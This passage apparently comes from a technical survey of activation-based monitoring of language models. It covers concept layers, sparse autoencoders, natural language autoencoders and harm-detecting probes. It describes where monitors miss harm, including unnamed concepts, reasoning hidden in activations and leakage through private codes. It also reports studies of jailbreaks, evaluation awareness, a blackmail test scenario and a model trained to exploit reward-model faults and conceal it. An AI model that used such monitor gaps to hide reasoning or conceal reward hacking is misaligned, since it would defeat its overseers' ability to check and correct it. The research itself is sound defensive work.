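Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They found that the module causes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% in a much larger model, but these figures exclude the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens.

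Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The version that follows instructions is further behind, at 33.6 against an average of 45.4 for five such models. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of this gap to a shortage of mathematics and code in the training data and a training schedule that hid too much of the text, rather than to interpretability. Any claim about how the design would perform at the size of current commercial models is an extrapolation.

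### What the named concepts leave out

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of each token's score comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for the final base model and 89.3% for the instruction-following one. These figures count named and unnamed concepts together. For example, if named concepts contribute 2.5 to a token's score of 6.0, unnamed concepts 2.8 and the residual 0.7, the module's share is 88%. A monitor that reads only the named concepts would cover 42% of the score.

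People can sometimes work out what an unnamed concept stands for after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, typing errors and numbers written as words. But this requires the auditor to interpret unlabelled features, as with an ordinary model.

It is also unclear how well Steerling would work without the residual. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without the residual, the version without it performed enough worse that they kept it. Their training was also meant to suppress overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but this overlap nearly doubled when they taught the model to follow instructions.

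A monitor of the concept layer could therefore miss a harmful request if the named concepts are only "chemistry" and "step-by-step instructions" and the unnamed part represents what makes it dangerous. Steerling has an advantage over an ordinary model here because its split is exact. An operator can see how much of each token's score the named concepts fail to explain and send passages with a large unexplained share to another check. A probe on the full activation *h* would cover all three parts.

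The position of the concept layer also leaves some information uninspected in both CB-LLM and Steerling. Both place it after the last layer of an otherwise ordinary transformer. The model can predict the next token only through this layer, but attention in earlier layers also carries information from one position to later ones without passing through it. In the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, the model might use "spider" only in the middle layers, and the concepts at the end might show only a number.

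### Can people correct errors through the concepts?

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on medical triage, using 400 patient messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 with a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients, and 12 of those contained a hazard. Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary open model, answered in free text, and the study checked their answers against a list of keywords to judge whether they had recognised the hazard.

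Neither model did well. Qwen recognised 45% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless messages. Steerling recognised 35% and wrongly flagged 30%, so its answers barely distinguished hazards from harmless messages.

For each message, Basu and colleagues then overwrote the scores of the 20 named concepts most associated with that message's type of hazard. The table gives the results for the 132 hazards that the physician wrote.

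| Change to Steerling's concepts | Misses corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every change made the model worse overall, and changing the hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones. Switching off the hazard concepts corrected some misses, which should not happen if those concepts controlled the answer. Most likely the edits disturbed the text, which flipped some answers in each direction.

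Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept layer's scores were below 0.01. This is weak evidence for their suggestion that the layer contributes very little, because with 33,732 named concepts, the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 per token, and a piece of text shouldn't express many more than that. The scores of the hazard concepts are more informative. They differed by only 0.002 on average between hazards that the model caught and ones it missed, so an intervention had little difference to act on.

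On Qwen, which has no concept layer, the best method added a direction computed from the difference between caught and missed cases. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 detections. Editing features from a sparse autoencoder changed no answers.

A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, while Qwen itself recognised 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report a 53-point gap between what the model represents and what it does. But AUROC and recall are different quantities, so the difference has no clear meaning. Qwen's recall also rose to 73% with a better method of reading its answers.

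The probe's score may be inflated too. Most of the hazards came from the physician and most of the harmless messages from real patients. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe does better, but part of its success could come from writing style. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for a person to review instead of relying on steering the model to correct itself, and this is still sensible.

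Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports much better results on a different task. Steerling gave harmful answers to 80% of a set of dangerous prompts, and to 29% after the company suppressed the concepts involved or copied in the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". Fine-tuning a similar model on 10,000 examples produced a smaller improvement. However, pushing a model towards one fixed refusal is easier than getting it to judge a medical case correctly. The method also assumes that something has already identified the prompt as harmful, and the company does not report how often the same intervention would make the model refuse harmless requests.

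There are fair objections to using the triage test against Steerling. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that the version available at the time was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced an instruction-following version only in June, as a preview by invitation. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, but the library is general and may lack the distinctions that triage requires. They also overwrote concept scores, while Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers.

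But the developers' own tests show some of the same weakness. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts that Madsen and colleagues tried to inject did not become active at any strength. Steering expressed the chosen concept somewhat more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was much worse. They traced this to the absence of such edits in training, and added short phases that trained the model to respond to them. This improved both the concept scores and the quality of the text. Correcting a model through named concepts may therefore require specific training as well as a suitable architecture.

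### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Developers can also make inspection harder. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a text classifier can check these. A model can instead feed its final activation back in as the next input, without choosing a token, and repeat this several times before it writes anything. Ten such steps through a 36-layer model amount to 360 layers of computation in sequence, with no text in between for a classifier to check.

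If a model reasons in its activations instead of in text, a monitor that reads only text would see just the question and the answer. It would miss the harmful plans and false assumptions that written reasoning sometimes reveals. Written reasoning is itself an incomplete record, and Madsen and colleagues note that it need not match the computation that produced the answer. Hidden steps can also pass more information from one step to the next, since an activation can hold far more than a token.

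Internal monitoring is still possible when a model reasons in hidden steps, since each step produces activations. Training the monitor is harder, because people label text and hidden steps produce none. A developer could label each chain of steps by the answer it led to, but this wouldn't show which step went wrong. A probe trained on ordinary tokens might also fail on hidden steps, because their activations may look quite different.

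If every hidden step had to pass through a concept layer inside the loop, the monitor would again have named concepts to read. Leakage would matter more there than in a classifier, because the model could use the low-order digits of its concept scores to pass other information from each step to the next.

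## Compressing activations after training

A concept layer has to be in place while the model trains. If the model is already trained, a developer can leave it unchanged and train a second network to compress its activations into something shorter or easier to read. The monitor reads only the compressed version, but the model still computes its output from the full activations, so whatever the compression drops can still affect the reply. By the data processing inequality, compression also can't add information about the input, so any benefit has to come from a format that is easier to read.

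### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then adds up the remaining features to rebuild the activation:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *h* is the activation, *z* has one entry per feature, and TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and replaces the rest with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. Training adjusts both tables to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

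L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Some versions add a penalty, λ Σ|zᵢ|, on the total strength of the features instead of fixing *k*. Without some limit of this kind, a network with enough features could just copy the activation.

Suppose that activations had two numbers and the dictionary three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which the encoder also uses. For h = (1.3, 1.6), the strengths are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. If *k* is 1, only the third feature is kept, and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65). The squared error is 0.0064, compared with a squared length of 4.25 for the activation. The error is small because the dictionary contains a direction close to this activation, and a larger dictionary makes that more likely. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used about 512,000 features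 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 active per token. They trained this autoencoder on 136 billion tokens and then on a further 7.7 billion from conversations.

None of this requires labelled examples, which is much of the appeal. The features have no names at first, so a language model usually reads the passages where each feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

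### Why good reconstruction doesn't ensure good monitoring

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by the fraction of variance it explains:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always returning the mean. The measure weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, whatever that variation is about.

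Suppose that activations vary along only two directions. The first has variance 99 and is unrelated to harm. Along the second, harmful and harmless cases each have variance 1, but the harmful ones are shifted by 3. Harmful cases are so rare that the shift adds almost nothing to the overall variance. If a compressor may keep only one direction, the results are:

| Direction kept | Variance retained | AUROC for harm |
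|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.5 |
| Second | 1% | 0.98 |

To get the last figure, take a random harmful case and a random harmless one. Their difference along the second direction has mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the chance that the harmful case scores higher is

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A compressor trained only to reconstruct would keep the first direction and leave the monitor guessing. A linear probe on the original activation would have no such trouble, because training would give the first direction a weight of about zero.

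Real activations have thousands of directions, so the loss may be less severe than this, but there is evidence that autoencoders do lose information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and checked how many of them the autoencoders found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one linear probe on a real model's activations and another on an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The second probe was significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

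Capacity limits what a compressed version can hold, however it is trained. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most

100 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 1,660 bits

or about a fortieth as much. Sixteen active features from a dictionary of 32,768 hold even less: about 196 bits to specify which features they are, and 256 bits for their strengths at 16 bits each. These are upper limits, and neither English text nor a real activation comes close to filling its room.

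A monitor may need very little of this information. Whether a request is harmful is a single bit, which fits easily in 1,660 bits. The difficulty is getting the compressor to keep the right information, and that depends on the training objective.

### Sparse features compared with plain probes

There is still a reasonable argument for training a detector on sparse features. If the features correspond to meaningful concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it might do better with few examples or on unfamiliar inputs.

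In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, using activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B. For each task they trained a linear probe on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared the probe with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations.

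For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the method that did best on separate validation data, as someone choosing in advance would have to. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever side had more methods. They then checked whether including feature probes among the options improved the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature probes lowered the average test score slightly.

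Features brought no improvement on average under three harder conditions where they should have had an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and, in a direct comparison with a plain probe, mislabeled up to half the training examples. On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, the feature probes often did worse than plain ones.

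One reason was that some selected features had little to do with the task. In a task on recognising the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while a third task needed all eight.

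The Google DeepMind study is closer to what a monitor has to do. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests even in prompts with a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help it is trained to refuse. They trained on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak and tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections with two new kinds. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, for synonyms of its key words, so a detector couldn't succeed by looking for alarming words.

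A plain linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, while about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the familiar kinds but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the plain probe. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

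Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got more favourable results. They took each feature's highest strength in a passage, kept the 1,000 features that best separated the classes, and trained a linear classifier on these maxima. The classifier outperformed a plain probe that read only the last token in tests on harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. With the most training data, as few as ten features gave competitive results on harassment.

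Taking the maximum makes sense for a sparse feature, because the feature is zero at most tokens and its maximum shows whether the concept appeared at all. A single entry of a raw activation can't be read this way, and taking the maximum of each entry made plain probes worse. But part of the advantage may come from reading the whole passage rather than from the features. Kantamneni and colleagues also found feature probes promising when they combined several tokens, but ordinary probes did about as well once they had improved them. Probes that combine scores across tokens would have been a stronger baseline for Tillman and Mossing's method than a last-token probe.

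The advantage also weakened on unfamiliar data. In two of four tests, feature probes did worse on unfamiliar data than plain probes that scored the same on familiar data, mainly when moving from English to other languages. Feature probes did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews when training examples were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token holds most of the signal for this task, so the maxima mainly added noise from the other tokens.

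A plain probe is therefore the better default for a known kind of harm with labelled examples. Feature probes are worth trying if a developer already has a good autoencoder and includes unfamiliar inputs when comparing the two kinds of probe.

Features were more useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to label. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before the comparison, because otherwise the plain probe might have relied on the brackets and looked better than it was. Even this use may not require an autoencoder, since Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets about as well with simpler methods.

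Every token in a conversation activates its own set of features, which is a further problem for an auditor who reads them. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn before compressing them. In their example, a small Qwen model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest feature for the averaged turn concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, while the per-token features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic.

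The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when given only the features, it identified the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with per-token ones. Averaging seems to suit an auditor who wants to know what kind of reply a model gave, but it is less suitable for finding one harmful sentence in a long answer.

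### Predictive Concept Decoders

If reconstruction is a poor objective, a developer can train the compressor on a different one. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to keep information that helps predict the text that follows.

The encoder resembles that of a sparse autoencoder. In their main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 16 of 32,768 concepts at each token. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, and it receives only those concepts, not the activations. For each training example, Huang and colleagues took 48 tokens of web text. Llama processed the first 32, the encoder compressed its activations at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16:

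L = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | earlier tokens of the last part, concepts)

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on this loss, then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to produce concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

To test the decoder on jailbreaks, they disguised 50 dangerous requests in three ways and kept the versions that got Llama to give instructions. They gave the decoder the concepts from the prompt, asked what the assistant was thinking about, and counted answers that named the harmful action. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder named the action 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%. The test included only successful jailbreaks, so it did not measure false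 alarms.

With another disguise, called 3 Words, removing the bottleneck after training, so that the decoder received full activations, more than tripled the rate. The activations evidently contained information about the harmful action that the 16 concepts did not convey. The researchers also asked Llama for the 9,950th prime number and nearby primes, and supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the shortcut, and did so most often without the bottleneck.

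In exchange for this loss, an auditor can check the decoder's answers against the concepts it received. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. As support, Huang and colleagues cite a concept related to legal contexts, which was among the strongest in 48 of the 50 cases. But that concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on almost any request. A comparison with harmless requests is needed to support the finding.

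The evidence is better for an error in arithmetic. Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of them. Earlier research had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

A sparse autoencoder produced better concepts than the predictive objective in some respects. With enough training data, a sparse autoencoder with 50 active features had features that were easier to describe. It also surfaced more directly relevant features when the researchers added a known concept to Llama's activations. But when they used a frozen sparse autoencoder as the encoder, the decoder answered questions about users poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together matters.

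### Natural language autoencoders

A list of features can describe an activation only in terms already in the dictionary. A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained its two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this explanation.

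h → explanation → ĥ

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under inspection, and neither can perform its task without initial training. For this training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, predicting what a language model would attend to at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage, the pair typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

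The next stage trains them together on the reconstruction error. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train because it chooses discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass back through those choices. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. The trained pairs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

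This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, which would be the same problem as leakage in a concept layer. Some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The summaries, together with a penalty in the later training, seem to have prevented this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points of an explanation, paraphrased it or translated it into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the meaning of the words, although the writing got worse as training continued.

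### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the autoencoders' explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the explanations referred to that language long before the reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

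This suggested that some training examples might pair a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. The explanations had led to a hypothesis that they could check without the autoencoder.

In another case, the model had to use a tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later used that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that it registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much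 individual features contribute to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

The audit also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in writing. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted the reply if any explanation referred to an evaluation. There is no direct way to confirm what the model represented, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

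A threshold of 5% is barely above the 4% from ordinary sessions, so the comparison is weak for evaluations near the threshold. The experiments that changed the model or the prompt are more convincing. Pushing activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic did not raise it on any of 11 evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

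Even so, the percentages don't show how often the model represents a situation as a test. In a scenario where the model could use blackmail, the explanations showed less awareness of being tested than the written replies did. The random sample of tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and even the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not reflect it.

A separate experiment tested whether the content of an explanation affects the output. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation at one token so that it described a penalty instead of a reward, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation made odd answers much more common, and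 had a larger effect than a random change. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the word "odd". However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden objective. Its training had described supposed faults in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those faults and conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the connection to reward models, while those from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through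 mentioned only some of the individual faults.

### Invented details and cost

The explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the input "substantial", and it stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

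The reconstructor can help somewhat in checking claims, since deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one did. However, the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these tests concern claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. It is unknown whether claims about the model's reasoning are wrong as often.

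This kind of error comes with using a language model to read activations, because the verbalizer may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A linear probe can also misclassify an example, but it can't invent content such as a chronicle. However, a verbalizer may detect information that no linear probe can extract, without anyone specifying what to look for.

The other obstacle to live monitoring is the amount of computation required. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about five million tokens. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

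Despite such limits, Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more work into monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that improving and deploying these monitors has become more urgent because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey says it now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

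## Training a detector on activations

The builder of a plain probe controls only the examples, the labels, the fitting and the rule for combining token scores.

Training a detector starts with defining what it should catch, precisely enough that different labellers would apply the definition in the same way. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built to catch misuse of its language model Beam. Its definition treats developing a security patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose is harmful. A definition must also cover cases where the model refuses a harmful request. For the Iris probe, the request counts as harmful and the refusal doesn't, so the probe's score should rise during the request and fall during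 the reply.

### Positive examples and near misses

If every harmful training example is about hacking and every harmless one is about cooking, a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting hacking as a topic. In use, it would flag harmless requests from security engineers. The harmless training examples therefore need to include some that closely resemble harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless questions that look like attacks, such as how intruders got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They also generated long conversations that seem to build up to an attack but never reach one. They included ordinary traffic in the harmless data too, since it is most of what a deployed monitor will process.

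Near misses can also be paired with harmful requests. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) generated questions about chemical weapons by combining one rule from a written policy, an invented asker, and a circumstance such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, they produced one request for prohibited information and one legitimate question on a related topic. Because both share a persona and circumstance, a probe gains little by learning to associate role-play with harm.

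Generated examples don't replace real ones, however. Alfano and colleagues produced many of their conversations with an automated attacker, a language model that tried to get other models to misuse tools. They compared a probe trained only on these conversations with one trained on a mixture that also included real use and data bought from vendors. Both training sets had a little over 300,000 labelled passages. They scored the probes by partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. The mixture raised the score from 0.698 to 0.836 on conversations from real use and vendors, and lowered it by only 0.007 on the generated ones.

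### Conversation, turn, chunk or token

A label can apply to anything from a whole conversation to a single token. Labels on smaller units locate the fault more precisely, but they require more judgements.

| Unit | What the labeller decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Whether anything in it is harmful | Refusals and unrelated work get the label "harmful" too |
| Turn | Whether one message is harmful | A long turn by an agent can mix harmful and harmless steps |
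| Chunk | Whether one request, action or explanation is harmful | Someone has to choose the boundaries |
| Token | Whether the harm lies in this particular word | An alarm a few words early counts as an error |

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and then to steal a colleague's password. The agent fixes the bug but refuses the second request. A single label for the whole conversation marks the bug fix and the refusal as harmful, along with the request to steal the password. Labeling each turn separates the refusal from that request. If the agent had instead stolen the password in one step of a fifty-step turn, only labels on chunks or tokens would separate the theft from the other 49 steps.

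Kramár and colleagues used one label per prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues used one per exchange between user and model. Some faults are confined to a much smaller piece of text, such as a single invented name in a hallucinated answer.

Alfano and colleagues label conversations in chunks. A language model first reads the whole conversation and picks chunk boundaries from a list of candidates, such as the ends of paragraphs, sentences and blocks of code. It keeps together text that serves the same step and starts a new chunk when the intent or behaviour changes. A harmful command and the reasoning that leads to it can therefore share a chunk. An alarm from the probe during that reasoning then counts as correct, whereas it would be penalised for being early if only the command were labelled.

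In the second stage, a language model labels each chunk using only the conversation up to that point. It works through a fixed tree of questions about the policy. When an answer is uncertain, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every branch followed leads to the same verdict. Otherwise the chunk stays in the training data as context, but its scores do not count towards the loss. The procedure left very few chunks unlabelled and produced just over a million labels for about 52,000 training conversations, or roughly 20 per conversation.

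Alfano and colleagues measured what the smaller units contribute by training pairs of probes with the same design and starting weights. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per conversation. The table gives the partial AUROCs for the first of three learning rates, and the other two showed the same pattern.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Ranking whole conversations |
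|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Training on chunk labels made the probe far better at locating harm within a conversation, but slightly worse at telling which conversations contained any. The small loss makes sense because conversation labels train the probe directly to pick out harmful conversations. Training on conversation labels doesn't, however, penalise a high score on the wrong part of a harmful conversation. An operator who only wants to send suspicious conversations to a reviewer can therefore do without chunk labels, while one who wants to interrupt the harmful step and let the rest continue needs them.

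Even with chunk labels, the Iris probe located harm imperfectly. At its looser alarm level, it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues read some of these apparent false alarms and found that many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. The same model also produced the test labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with it, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

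### Recording activations and fitting

Once the examples are labeled, the builder runs each one through the unchanged model and stores the activations. The examples need not come from that model. Alfano and colleagues passed all their conversations through Beam, including ones that other models had written. This makes more data usable but can reduce the detector's performance. On conversations that Beam had written, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations scored 0.897, while one trained on Beam's own scored 0.926.

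He and colleagues tested whether the residual stream is the best thing to store. In its place, they tried reading only what attention adds at each layer, or only what the feed-forward network adds. For chemical weapons, the feed-forward additions scored 7 to 12 points higher than the residual stream on all three models, measured by a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. For biology the gains were smaller, and the best source depended on the model.

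There is a possible explanation in the arithmetic. Their probes read every layer at once, so a probe on the residual stream could already recover a layer's total contribution by subtraction:

hₖ − hₖ₋₁ = aₖ + fₖ

A probe on the residual stream cannot separate the attention part *a* from the feed-forward part *f*. If the signal is mostly in *f*, a probe trained directly on *f* avoids the noise from *a*. Builders who are recording activations for the first time should probably store the residual stream, *a* and *f* for a small sample and compare them.

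Another option is to change what the model computes by adding a prompt about the monitoring task before reading the activations. Tillman and Mossing found that probes then needed fewer examples and generalised well. The disadvantage is that the model has to do extra processing for the monitor, whereas an ordinary probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

Fitting then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a loss. For a single score *s* with p = sigmoid(s), the usual loss is

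ℓ(s, y) = −ln p if the label *y* is "harmful", and −ln(1 − p) if it is "harmless"

A probability of 0.9 on a harmful example gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. With thousands of weights and few examples, a probe can reach a low loss by fitting chance patterns in the training data, so builders usually penalise large weights, which is called weight decay. In *attention probes*, the research group EleutherAI set aside a fifth of its data for the final test. It chose among four strengths of weight decay by cross-validation, which means splitting the remaining data into five parts, training on four, checking on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for checking.

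### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores each token still needs a rule for turning those scores into one decision. The simplest is the mean of the *n* scores:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

In the earlier prompt of 10,000 tokens, where 20 adjacent harmful tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the mean score is −0.99 and the maximum is +5. With an alarm level of 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half, only the maximum detects the harmful tokens. But the maximum also raises a false alarm if a harmless prompt has one stray token at +8 among tokens at −1.

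A moving average is a compromise between the two. It updates at each token, and the monitor uses its highest value:

mₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁

The constant α determines how quickly old scores fade. Anthropic introduced this kind of probe in June 2025 with α set to 0.5, and Kramár and colleagues used the same value. At 0.5, old scores fade too quickly to offset the stray token in the example, since 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5. With α = 0.1, the value that He and colleagues used, the result is −0.1, which is the same as the highest ten-token average, (8 − 9)/10.

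| Rule | 20 adjacent harmful tokens at +5 | One harmless token at +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | +5.0 | +8.0 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | +5.0 | +3.5 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.1 | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| Highest ten-token average | +5.0 | −0.1 |

Only the last two rules classify both cases correctly. They would fail if only two or three scattered tokens were harmful, but a passage with usable instructions is normally longer than that.

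The rules so far treat all tokens alike. An attention probe learns which ones to count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of features *y*. Two learned lists of weights then do separate jobs, with *q* setting how much a token counts and *v* giving its score:

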